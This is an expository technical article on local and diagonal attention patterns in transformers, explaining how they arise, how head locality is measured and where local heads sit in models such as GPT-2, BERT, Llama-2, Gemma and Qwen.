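# Diagonal and near-diagonal attention in the early layers of transformers

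## Attention matrices, diagonals and bands

Transformers are the neural networks behind nearly all large language models and many image, video and speech systems. Their central operation, attention, combines information from different positions in the input. It computes a number for every pair of positions, and these numbers form a square matrix. In many trained transformers, the large numbers lie along the diagonal or in a narrow band beside it, so each position draws mostly on itself and its close neighbours. Researchers often associate this pattern with the early layers.

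### From text to an attention matrix

A language model cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and trained it to translate English into German with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. In an image model a token is usually a small square patch of the picture, and in a speech model a short slice of sound. The model then turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding.

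These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, six in the encoder of the original transformer and 96 in GPT-3. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which works on every token separately. Both steps add their output to the token's vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Attention in the first layer uses only the embeddings and whatever position information the model supplies. By the twentieth layer, the vectors already contain information from other tokens, so a head there can attend only to nearby positions and still pass on information that came from distant ones.

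The attention step consists of several heads that run in parallel, each with its own weights and attention matrix. The original transformer had eight heads per layer. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads' outputs add up in the residual stream, so it makes sense to study them one at a time.

To build that matrix, a head multiplies the residual stream of each token by three learned matrices. This yields a query, a key and a value. The query and the key serve only for matching, while the value is the content that moves. The score of the token at position i against the token at position j is the dot product of the first token's query and the second token's key, divided by the square root of their length dₖ:

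sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

The division keeps the scores in a sensible range. If the components of queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance dₖ, and for long vectors the largest score would swamp the rest. A function known as softmax then turns each row of scores into weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The table of these weights, A, is the attention matrix. Row i contains the weights that the token at position i places on each position j. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors, multiplies the average by another learned matrix and adds the result to the token's residual stream. Vaswani and colleagues write attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V, where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of all tokens.

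Suppose the text is "the cat sat" and the scores for "sat" are 0 against "the", 1 against "cat" and 2 against itself. The exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The weights in a row always add up to one, so a head has to put weight on some tokens even when none of them is useful.

Elhage and colleagues point out that the query and key weights affect the scores only through their product, the query-key matrix, which sets how any two token vectors score against each other. They also note that where information comes from is determined separately from what information moves, since the value weights play no part in the attention matrix. A picture of an attention matrix therefore shows the source of the information but not its content.

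Models that generate text predict each token from the ones before it, so a causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later ones. Before the softmax, the mask sets every score with j > i to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every entry above the diagonal of the attention matrix is zero. Row 1 then has a single nonzero entry, which is always 1. Models that process a whole text or image at once have no such mask, and their matrices have nonzero entries on both sides of the diagonal.

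### What the patterns look like

The pictures below show five causally masked attention matrices for a text of six tokens. Each row represents a token that receives information, and each column a token that supplies it. A # marks a large weight and a dot a small one.

```
diagonal       lag 1          band           column         blocks

#              #              #              #              #
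. #            # .            # #            # .            # #
. . #          . # .          # # #          # . .          . . #
. . . #        . . # .        . # # #        # . . .        . . # #
. . . . #      . . . # .      . . # # #      # . . . .      . . . . #
. . . . . #    . . . . # .    . . . # # #    # . . . . .    . . . . # #
```

When a head's attention lies entirely on the main diagonal (i = j), each token attends only to itself. The head outputs a transformed copy of each token's own vector and moves no information between tokens, so it is in effect another per-token operation.

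A sub-diagonal at lag k holds the entries where a token attends to the position k steps before it. At lag 1, every token except the first attends to its immediate predecessor. A head that does almost only this is a previous-token head. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call these lines slashes in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they found some slashes at lags of 0, 1 and 2 and others at lags above 500. A clean slanting line therefore indicates local attention only if it lies close to the main diagonal.

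A band is the main diagonal and all entries within a fixed distance of it, two steps in the picture. Attention within a band gives each token a blend of its recent context. A head that puts most of its weight inside a narrow band is a local head, and the previous-token head is a special case. Real bands are more ragged than the one in the picture. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), the averaged attention map of a language model's local heads has a sawtooth edge. Inside a phrase such as "by the way", attention stays on nearby tokens, and at the start of a new phrase it abruptly reaches further back.

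A column appears when every token attends to the same position, usually the first, which is called an attention sink. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, trained simple classifiers to recover the topic of a text from the vector at each position, in three models. At the positions with the most attention, accuracy was no better than chance, which is evidence against the idea that the model gathers a summary of the text at the sink. In the two models that put a special start token before every text, moving that token to position 8 moved the sink there too.

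Blocks are square tiles of the matrix. In the last picture, the tokens form pairs, and information moves only within a pair. Blocks can also lie off the diagonal. A block covering rows 5 and 6 and columns 1 and 2 would carry information from the first pair to the third.

The top left corner is the same in all five pictures, and the first few rows hardly differ. A head that spreads its weight equally over all the tokens the mask allows still puts half of token 2's weight on the main diagonal, but only a hundredth of token 100's. Short texts therefore make almost any head look local, which is one reason measuring locality takes care.

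### Where the order of tokens comes from

Nothing in the attention formula refers to position. Each score depends on two vectors, and a weighted sum is the same whatever the order of its terms. Without a mask, shuffling the input tokens therefore shuffles the outputs in the same way. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics of attention, contains a short proof. For example, the word "dog" would get the same vector in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

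A first layer with neither a mask nor position information could still produce something like a main diagonal, because a token's query can match its own key on content alone. The diagonal would be imperfect because repeated tokens have identical keys. If "the" occurs twice, both copies receive the same weight. The layer could not produce a consistent sub-diagonal, because nothing in its computation indicates which token is one step back.

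Designers therefore supply position information. Models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-3, have one trained vector for each position up to some maximum length and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed vectors of sine and cosine values and found that learned ones gave nearly identical results.

*RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposed rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which leaves the embeddings unchanged and acts inside every attention layer. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at different rates for different pairs. The rotations affect the dot product only through the difference between the query's and key's angles, so for a given query and key the score depends on the distance i − j. Many language models now use RoPE by default,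 and it is one of the most likely causes when a head shows a band.

The causal mask also gives a model some information about token order, even without positional encodings. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, explains this with the sequences (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, c draws on the same three tokens in both sequences, so its output is identical. The outputs for a and b differ, because a can draw only on itself in the first sequence but on both a and b in the second, and the reverse holds for b. The second layer takes these differing vectors as input, so its output for c can differ too, which allows the model to tell the sequences apart at the last position.

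*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) compared 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with and without positional encodings. Causal models reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better, of 13.05 with learned positions and 13.10 without any positional encoding. Models without a causal mask, trained to fill in missing words, reached 4.06 with learned positions and 147.18 without. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict a token's position from its vector. In the causal model without encodings, they found no position information at the first layer, but it appeared within four layers. The causal mask therefore helps least with position in the early layers, where local attention is most often reported.

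It is less clear whether the causal mask biases attention toward nearby tokens or toward the start of the sequence. *Behind RoPE* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that the second layer of a simplified transformer without trained weights scores nearby tokens higher. In the experiments of *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), however, the mask without positional encodings produced a bias toward the start of the sequence. The mask also affects attention in models that use RoPE. The softmax for token i divides by a sum of i terms, so the weights depend on absolute position even where the scores do not. In attention from the first five tokens, Ruscio and colleagues attribute 49% to 80% of the absolute-position signal to the mask, depending on the model. Beyond the first 25 tokens, the signal is small.

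### Banded and block-sparse masks

A head can learn to produce a band in its attention matrix, or a designer can impose one. A banded mask, or sliding window, sets the score to minus infinity wherever two tokens are more than a fixed distance apart, just as the causal mask does for later tokens. Vaswani and colleagues suggested restricting attention to a neighbourhood to handle very long sequences, because this reduces computation. For 1,000 tokens, a causal matrix has 500,500 entries to compute, while a window that covers each token and the 99 before it leaves about 95,000. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the first number and doubles the second. However, information from outside the window can reach a token only in stages, over several layers.

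A block-sparse mask keeps or skips whole square tiles, which suits graphics processors because they multiply matrices tile by tile. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in a survey of transformer variants, describe a simple version in which the text is split into separate blocks and each token attends only within its own. This treats neighbours unequally. In the last of the five pictures, token 6 can attend to token 5, but token 5 cannot attend to token 4 because a block boundary lies between them. A banded mask has no such boundaries. Many designs combine a band with a few global positions to which every token may attend, which adds some columns to the band.

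### The claim about early layers

*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* gives a typical version of the common view. In the early layers of language models, attention weights "often concentrate near the diagonal" and fall off with distance roughly like a bell curve, a pattern that captures local dependencies between words. In late layers, attention is more diffuse. *Emergent musical properties of a transformer under contrastive self-supervised learning* (2025) reports the same progression in a 12-layer model of music, which attends to neighbouring tokens in the third layer and to the whole sequence in deeper ones. People often infer from local attention in the first layers that these layers must be comparing each token with its neighbours and finding them similar.

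Not every transformer has a diagonal band in its early layers. The small two-layer model in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) has no band in either layer, only columns near the start of the sequence. The average distance between a token and what it attended to was 0.28 to 0.38 of the sequence length, compared with about 0.33 for perfectly even attention.

High scores along a diagonal do not necessarily mean that the tokens being compared are similar. The dot product of two unit vectors measures how closely they point in the same direction, but queries and keys come from different learned matrices, and with RoPE much of the score can come from distance alone. Cheng and colleagues found that slashes persist when the prompt consists of random tokens. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compares the heads' outputs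 for different tokens instead of the attention weights. These similarities are spread out in the first layer and concentrate along the diagonal only in the middle layers.

A banded attention mask could exploit this pattern in early layers. If the heads there put almost no weight outside a narrow band, the mask should remove only weights that are already close to zero, and the model should barely change. But small weights can add up over thousands of distant tokens, so this needs testing on the model's output as well as its attention matrices.

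## How the locality of a head is measured

Some measures of a head's locality add up the attention weight near the main diagonal, and others average the distance between each token and the tokens it attends to. Entropy measures how widely the head spreads its weight. The same head can be local by one measure and broad by another. A score is hard to interpret without a baseline, which is the value that uniform attention would produce.

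### Weight on diagonals and in bands

The simplest measure is main-diagonal mass, the average of Aᵢᵢ over all tokens i. It equals 1 when every token attends only to itself. Under a causal mask, if token i spreads its attention evenly, Aᵢᵢ is 1/i. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) includes main-diagonal mass among eight numbers that describe a head.

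The slash score extends this to any sub-diagonal:

slash score at lag k = average of Aᵢ,ᵢ₋ₖ over all i > k

Cheng and colleagues call a head slash-dominant at lag k if this score, averaged over 500 prompts, is at least 0.1. They cut every prompt to 6,000 tokens and exclude entries involving the first four positions to keep attention sinks out of the score. Uniform attention would then score about 0.0012 on the main diagonal, so the threshold is roughly 80 times higher. A head can still pass it with 90% of its weight elsewhere, so a slash-dominant head is not necessarily local.

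For lags of 500 and more, Cheng and colleagues lower the threshold to 0.001, five times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly over a 5,000-token context. They skip lags 5 to 499 because, they argue, related meanings among nearby tokens affect attention there and would blur the effect of position. Their counts therefore do not locate the edges of a wide band.

Band mass adds up the weight on the current token and the w − 1 tokens before it:

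band mass = average over i of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ, with j running from i − w + 1 to i

A head's locality can be measured as the share of its attention weight that falls on the last w tokens, including the current one. This measure suits heads with ragged bands, because the score doesn't depend on where in the window the weight lies. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far scores w/i at position i, once i is at least w. With a window of 1,024 tokens, this baseline is 0.5 at position 2,048. Every head scores 1 for the first 1,024 tokens, because the window covers all the tokens so far.

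Olszowiec and colleagues divide band mass by this baseline, using a window of five tokens, and call the result local enrichment. Evenly spread attention scores 1, and a higher score means that more of the weight falls on nearby tokens. For a strictly local head, the score grows with the length of the text, although they write that none of their eight measures does. A head that always puts 0.9 of its weight on the last five tokens scores 3.6 at token 20 and 36 at token 200.

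### Attention distance

Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, studied the small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. For each head they computed the average number of tokens between the two ends of its attention:

attention distance = Σ Aᵢⱼ (i − j) / Σ Aᵢⱼ

The sums run over all pairs of tokens with j ≤ i in 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. For models without a causal mask, |i − j| replaces i − j. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version for models that produce text by removing noise over several steps. In image models, distance is measured on the grid of patches. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) leaves out the classification token because it has no position on the grid.

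In a text of n tokens, two-way attention spread evenly over all tokens has an average distance of (n² − 1)/(3n), or about a third of the length. Under a causal mask, token i can attend only to tokens at distances from 0 to i − 1, which average (i − 1)/2. Averaging again over all tokens gives (n − 1)/4, about a quarter of the length. For 1,000 tokens, the two baselines are about 333 and 250.

Dividing the distance by the length makes texts of different sizes comparable, and there are two ways to do it. The first divides by the length of the whole text, which keeps the baselines at 1/3 and 1/4. The second, used by Olszowiec and colleagues, divides each token's distance by the number of tokens visible to it, which raises the causal baseline to about 1/2. In a causal model, a relative distance of 0.3 is therefore greater than the baseline for even attention under the first method and much smaller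 under the second.

Neither raw nor relative distance suits every head. When a head spreads its weight evenly, its raw distance grows with the length of the text even though its behaviour stays the same, which is why Olszowiec and colleagues normalise. But a previous-token head always has a raw distance of 1, while its relative distance falls from 0.1 at token 10 to 0.001 at token 1,000.

### How a sink distorts the distance

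A causal head on a four-token text might have this attention matrix:

```
1.0
0.6   0.4
0.5   0.2   0.3
0.5   0.1   0.2   0.2
```

The first row is always 1, so it is best left out. In the second row, 0.6 of the weight is one position back, which gives a distance of 0.6. The third row gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.2, and the fourth gives 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.9. The average distance is 1.23. Even attention within each of these three rows would give 0.5, 1 and 1.5, an average of 1, so by this measure the head is less local than one that attends evenly.

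Most of that distance comes from the first column, which holds at least half the weight in every row. Suppose the first token is a sink and we drop it. Rescaling the remaining weights so that each row adds up to 1 gives (1), (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). Their distances are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The baseline also falls, to 0.5, so the head now counts as slightly more local than even attention. Including the sink had tripled the measured distance and made the head count as less local than the baseline.

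The problem is just as serious in real models. In GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov found that 57% of all attention went to the first token, and over 97% in some heads. They excluded this attention before computing distances but did not rescale each row, so tokens that attend less to the first token count for more in their average. In the four-token example, their formula gives 0.43 instead of 0.4.

The table below compares four idealised heads at token 100 of a causal model. The band is five tokens wide, and the relative distance uses the visible context.

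| Measure at token 100 | Even attention | Previous-token head | Pure sink head | Half sink, half previous token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-diagonal mass | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight at lag 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Band mass | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Attention distance | 49.5 | 1 | 99 | 50 |
| Relative distance | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Entropy divided by its maximum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

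The first and last heads have almost the same attention distance, although one spreads its weight evenly over all tokens and the other puts all its weight on two. Olszowiec and colleagues describe two heads like the last one in the looped language model Ouro-1.4B. These heads put about 13 times as much weight on the last five tokens as even attention would, but about half of their attention goes to the first token. Another head in the same layer is close to a pure sink, with 0.94 of its weight on the first token and a relative distance of 0.94.

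Dropping the first column also discards genuine local attention by the second token, whose previous token is the first. This hardly matters in a text of thousands of tokens, but it does in a short sentence. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* instead caps each distance at a fixed window, so a distant sink still adds something, but no more than the size of the window.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely a token spreads its attention, regardless of where the weight goes:

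Hᵢ = −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ln Aᵢⱼ

The entropy of a row of attention weights is 0 when all the weight is on one token and reaches its maximum, ln i, when the weight is spread evenly over i tokens. Dividing the entropy by that maximum gives a number between 0 and 1. The last row of the four-token example has an entropy of 1.22 out of a possible 1.39, which gives 0.88.

Entropy alone cannot identify a local head, because a previous-token head and a pure sink head both have an entropy of 0. In GPT-2, Vig and Belinkov found only a moderate correlation of 0.61 between entropy and attention distance. The head with the longest distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41. It attends to individual words in repeated phrases, which are often far apart. Low entropy and a short distance together indicate a sharp local head, so *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*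 treats the two measures as complementary.

Additional measures add less information than their number suggests, because they are correlated. Olszowiec and colleagues found that their eight measures vary along only about two independent directions. A sink head, for example, scores high on both first-token weight and distance.

### Averages, text length and thresholds

Many studies report one average per layer, which can hide a few local heads. If a layer has 12 heads and, on a text of 1,000 tokens, two attend only to the previous token while ten attend evenly, the average attention distance is about 208 tokens. The layer therefore looks broad, since the average would be 250 if every head attended evenly. Averaging the attention matrices instead makes the same layer look local, with a clear line at lag 1 whose weight of about 0.17 would pass the threshold of Cheng and colleagues.

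Vig and Belinkov found large differences between heads even within a layer. In the first layer of GPT-2, one head attends mainly to the current token and another spreads its weight over all previous tokens. Averaging over all the heads in a layer would hide these differences. *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* avoids this by sorting heads into local and global groups before averaging.

Averaging over a text introduces another bias, because short distances occur more often than long ones. In a text of 50 tokens, 49 pairs of tokens are one step apart but only one pair is 49 steps apart. When Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) plot attention by relative position in *Telling BERT's Full Story*, they correct for this by dividing the total weight at each distance by the number of times that distance occurs.

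The length of the text also changes how many heads pass a fixed threshold. In a text of 40 tokens, even attention has a main-diagonal mass of 0.107, so a head that attends evenly would pass a threshold of 0.1 if the first positions were not excluded. At 6,000 tokens, the same head would fall far below the threshold. Pascual and colleagues used texts of at most 64 tokens and Cheng and colleagues used 6,000, so their counts of local heads are not comparable.

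The threshold matters even when the length stays the same. Cheng and colleagues note that a low threshold admits too many heads and a high one too few. They replaced the prompts with random tokens and found that most slash-dominant heads kept more than half of their original score, but they had to lower the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 to keep most of these heads in the count.

Some studies use a ranking instead of a threshold. *Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models* ranks the heads in each layer by attention distance and calls the quarter with the shortest distances local. The rankings are stable, with a mean correlation of 0.94 across 700 samples. But this definition makes a quarter of the heads in every layer local, even if none of them attends more to nearby tokens, so it cannot be used to test whether early layers contain more local heads than late ones.

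Different rankings also select different heads. *BOSCH* (Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of choosing which heads in Qwen3 models to restrict to a window of 1,024 tokens. Two of them come from studies of BERT, a 2018 language model that processes text in both directions. One of these, DCAM, ranks heads by their attention weight inside a window. The two BERT methods chose similar heads, but these were quite different from the heads chosen by the methods that best preserved the models' performance.

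With half the heads restricted, the smallest model's score at finding a fact in a long text fell from 92.7 to 12.3 when DCAM chose the heads, but only to 76.4 when they were chosen by FISHER, a method adapted from pruning. The gap was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 84.4 with DCAM and 89.3 with FISHER. High band mass is therefore weak evidence that a head can do without distant tokens. A small share of its attention may go to a distant token that the model needs.

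### Sorting patterns automatically

Researchers can let an algorithm group heads with similar patterns instead of choosing a threshold by hand. Guan, Leng and colleagues did this for the 384 heads of BERT-large in *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020). They ran 1,000 samples from a question-answering dataset through the model and described each head by 21 numbers: the weight on the token itself, four weights on special tokens and punctuation, and 16 weights in successive distance windows. They then grouped the heads with k-means, which places a chosen number of centres among the data points and assigns each point to the nearest one.

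With four centres, 25.56% of the heads formed a diagonal group, with large weights at short distances. The other groups had evenly spread weights, vertical stripes on special tokens, or a mixture of the two. The grouping was stable, with at least 94% of the assignments agreeing when Guan and colleagues fitted it repeatedly on random halves of the data.

The groups also differed in how much the model depended on them. Removing the diagonal heads cut accuracy on the question-answering task from 82.85% to 4.59%, while removing the vertical heads cut it only to 81.42%. The groups differ in size, so the two tests removed different numbers of heads.

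Guan and colleagues still chose the number of groups themselves. They also obtained stable groups with three and five centres, but could not interpret them. Each of their distance windows spans a sixteenth of the text, or 20 tokens in a text of 320. "Diagonal" therefore covers a fairly wide band that grows with the text, although the weight on the token itself is kept separate.

Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, treat attention matrices as greyscale images. Their model, AP-MAE, is a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. They trained a separate version for each of three StarCoder2 code-writing models, using 72 million attention matrices per version. Each matrix covers 256 tokens of Java code and is divided into tiles of 32 by 32 entries. Half of the tiles are hidden during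 training.

Sinks also affect this method, because a few very large weights dominate the reconstruction error. Katzy and colleagues therefore take the logarithm of every weight. Without this step, the network failed to reconstruct the hidden tiles properly. But the logarithm also makes faint lines easier to see, so a diagonal in the transformed picture may hold only a small share of the attention weight.

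After training, AP-MAE turns each attention matrix into a vector of 512 numbers. Katzy and colleagues reduced each vector to eight numbers and clustered the results separately for each head, using an algorithm that finds dense regions and does not need the number of clusters in advance. The patterns included a strong diagonal over the preceding few tokens, vertical lines, mixtures of both, and squares with bright diagonals. Few clear patterns remained when the input was random tokens.

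Guan and colleagues average 1,000 samples before grouping, so each head belongs to exactly one type. AP-MAE groups individual matrices, and some heads in the StarCoder2 models produced many different patterns. For such a head, a single locality score averages over different behaviours. A weakness of AP-MAE is that it compares whole pictures, so similar square patterns at different scales ended up in separate groups. A change in text length might have a similar effect, but Katzy and colleagues tested only one length.

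### Attention weight and contribution

All these measures use attention weights, but a large weight does not guarantee a large effect on the head's output. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the vector that each token actually adds:

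contribution of token j to token i = ‖Aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

Here f(xⱼ) is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix. In the last row of the four-token example, the weights are 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose f(xⱼ) has length 0.1 for the first token and 1 for the others. The contributions are then 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, so the token with the largest weight contributes least. Using contributions instead of weights reduces the attention distance of that row from 1.9 to 1.

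Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. In one head of the second layer, the length of f(x) ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The separator token, which marks the end of a passage, often received very large weights, but its transformed vectors tended to be shorter where the weights were larger (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Correcting for vector length therefore matters most for the columns of an attention matrix.

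The length of a token's transformed vector may also affect the near-diagonal band. Kobayashi and colleagues found that more frequent words had shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between frequency rank and length across the vocabulary. Attention weights showed almost no such relation. A neighbouring word like "the" will therefore usually contribute less than its attention weight suggests. Vector length is also an incomplete measure of influence, because two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out.

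Pascual and colleagues use gradients instead. They calculate how strongly a head's output would change if one of its input vectors changed slightly, and express this as a share of the total over all tokens. In BERT-base, the correlation between these shares and the attention weights within each head was above 0.7 for all but two heads and above 0.85 for 90% of heads.

The apparent conflict with Kobayashi and colleagues arises because their method measures how much a token adds to the output, while the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that token. A small change in any token's vector passes through the same value and output matrices and is then scaled by that token's attention weight, so the gradient depends mostly on the weight. The length of the value vector affects how much the token adds but has little effect on the gradient.

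When Pascual and colleagues instead traced the gradients back to the original input tokens, the correlation with attention weights fell below 0.5 for most heads after four layers. The median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. By then, the vector at each position contains information from many other tokens. For heads with a clear diagonal in their attention matrix, the contributions of the input tokens were much more diffuse than the attention weights, although tokens near the diagonal still tended to contribute most.

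The two methods also lead to different conclusions about the separator token. Pascual and colleagues conclude that BERT stores general context there, and that heads which attend to it collect information from the whole text. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that these heads collect very little. The gradient shares always add up to 1, so they show where a head's information comes from but not how much there is. A head could therefore draw on the whole text and still add almost nothing.

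## Where local heads sit in trained language models

The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) reports that heads in BERT's earlier layers are local. Measurements of individual heads only partly support this. In several models, heads that attend to the previous token are more common in the first two layers than elsewhere. But heads that attend to the current token are often in the middle or at the end of the network, and some of the heads with the broadest attention in GPT-2 and BERT are in the first layer.

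### GPT-2 and BERT

The studies from 2019 and 2020 used models that are small by current standards, and mostly short texts. In GPT-2 small, Vig and Belinkov found the longest attention distances in the deepest layers, as the common view predicts, but the shortest in layers 2 to 4, counting from 0. They suggest that distances are longer in layers 0 and 1 because many heads there have high entropy.

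Attention distance also varies greatly from head to head. The standard deviation across heads was 3.6 tokens, more than half the distance of six or seven tokens that uniform attention would give over a sentence of average length (27.7 tokens). Of all 144 heads, the one with the most fixed pattern is a previous-token head in layer 4. Its variability score is 0.004, on a scale from 0 (identical behavior on every text) to 1.

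Vig and Belinkov left out attention to the first token, so the sink alone does not explain the longer distances in deep layers. Heads in the first layers put little weight on that token, so their distances reflect nearly all of their attention. But some heads in deeper layers have less than 3% of their attention left after the exclusion, and their distances reflect only that remainder.

BERT has no causal mask, so its heads can attend to the next token as well as the previous one. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens through BERT-base and looked for heads that put more than half of their attention on a single neighbour. Four heads put that much on the previous token, in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 (counting from 1). Five put that much on the next token, with one each in layers 1, 3 and 6 and two in layer 2. Six of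 these nine heads are in the first third of the network and none are in the last third. Most of BERT's heads put little weight on the current token, so the main diagonal is faint.

Nine heads are only 6% of the total, but the 50% threshold can miss local heads in the middle of the network. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention goes to the separator token. A head that puts 60% of its attention there and 40% on the previous token would not count as local, even though the previous token is the only word it attends to.

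*When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning* (2020) gives some evidence that special tokens hide diagonals in this way. It sorts the attention patterns of heads that survive pruning, first by their raw weights and then with each weight multiplied by the length of the vector it scales. With the second method, which reduces the influence of special tokens, more heads count as diagonal and fewer as a mixture of a diagonal and vertical stripes.

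The pattern types in that study come from Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*. They labelled about 400 attention matrices by hand as vertical, diagonal, vertical and diagonal, block or heterogeneous, and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. "Diagonal" means attention to the previous or following token, so it refers to the diagonals on either side of the main one. Heterogeneous patterns, which have no fixed structure, made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. The remaining heads attended mainly to neighbours, special tokens or whole sentences.

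Kovaleva and colleagues report these shares by task, not by layer, so they do not show which layers contain the diagonal heads. They found that further training on a specific task changed the last two layers most, for every task but one. This is indirect evidence that the attention patterns in earlier layers come largely from the original training on general text, and they attribute the diagonals to that stage.

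Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) mapped local heads by layer in *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*. They studied BERT-base on four language tasks, using 1,000 test sentences for each, and the encoders of two translation models. They scored each head by dividing its average attention weight on tokens within two positions of the current token, including that token, by its average weight on all tokens. A head that spreads its attention evenly scores 1. In four of these six cases, more than a quarter of the heads scored above 3. These heads were spread across the layers, with fewer in the later ones.

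Like local enrichment, this score depends on the length of the text. In a 30-token sentence, a score of 3 means that half of the attention falls within the five-token window, but in a 60-token sentence it means that only a quarter does. Some heads on the map may therefore have most of their attention outside the window.

Pande and colleagues also calculated how strongly each layer's attention output responds to small changes in its input vectors. At every layer, the output was on average more sensitive to a token within the five-token window than to a more distant one, even when the distant token had a grammatical link to the word in question. But a sentence has many more distant tokens than near ones, so the distant tokens could still have more influence in total.

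BERT's early layers also show locality on the scale of a passage, which can be much wider than a band of a few tokens. Pascual and colleagues traced which original words contributed to each position when BERT read two passages separated by a special token. In the early layers, each position drew mostly on words from its own passage, which produced blocks in their maps. They found no such blocks deeper than layer 4, so information seems to stay within a passage at first and cross between passages later.

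### The first two layers of Llama-2

Llama-2-7B, a language model with 32 layers, shows a sharper division between its first two layers and the rest. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, averaged its attention scores over 256 sentences. In layers 0 and 1, recent tokens scored higher than distant ones. In every layer from layer 2 onwards, the model attended heavily to the first token.

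Xiao and colleagues averaged the scores from before the softmax. This matters because the weights of almost any head look local in a text as short as their 16-token sentences. The scores do not have this problem, since they would be equal for a head that attends evenly.

Sentences of 16 tokens, however, are too short to show how wide a band is. A head that attends mostly to the last five tokens and one that attends mostly to the last 500 could both show scores that fall with distance. The strong column in later layers does not rule out local attention there. A head that gives 80% of its weight to the first token and 20% to the previous token still has a line at lag 1, although the column is much stronger.

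### Head counts in Gemma, Llama 3 and Qwen

Cheng and colleagues list the heads that put an average of at least 10% of their attention on a single sub-diagonal in 6,000-token prompts. The lists cover lags 0 to 4 in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The study is from 2026, but the models are from 2024.

The table groups the listed heads by quarter of the network's depth. A quarter is seven layers in Gemma and Qwen and eight in Llama. Some heads pass at several lags, and the "any lag" rows count each of these heads once.

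| Model and lag | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, lag 0 | 22 | 21 | 7 | 27 | 77 |
| Gemma, lag 1 | 22 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 39 |
| Gemma, lag 2 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Gemma, lag 3 or 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Gemma, any lag** | 44 | 25 | 13 | 32 | 114 |
| Llama, lag 0 | 7 | 17 | 14 | 23 | 61 |
| Llama, lag 1 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 12 | 50 |
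| Llama, lag 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama, lag 3 or 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Llama, any lag** | 23 | 27 | 19 | 32 | 101 |
| Qwen, lag 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 5 | 23 |
| Qwen, lag 1 | 43 | 11 | 9 | 23 | 86 |
| Qwen, lag 2 | 25 | 6 | 10 | 2 | 43 |
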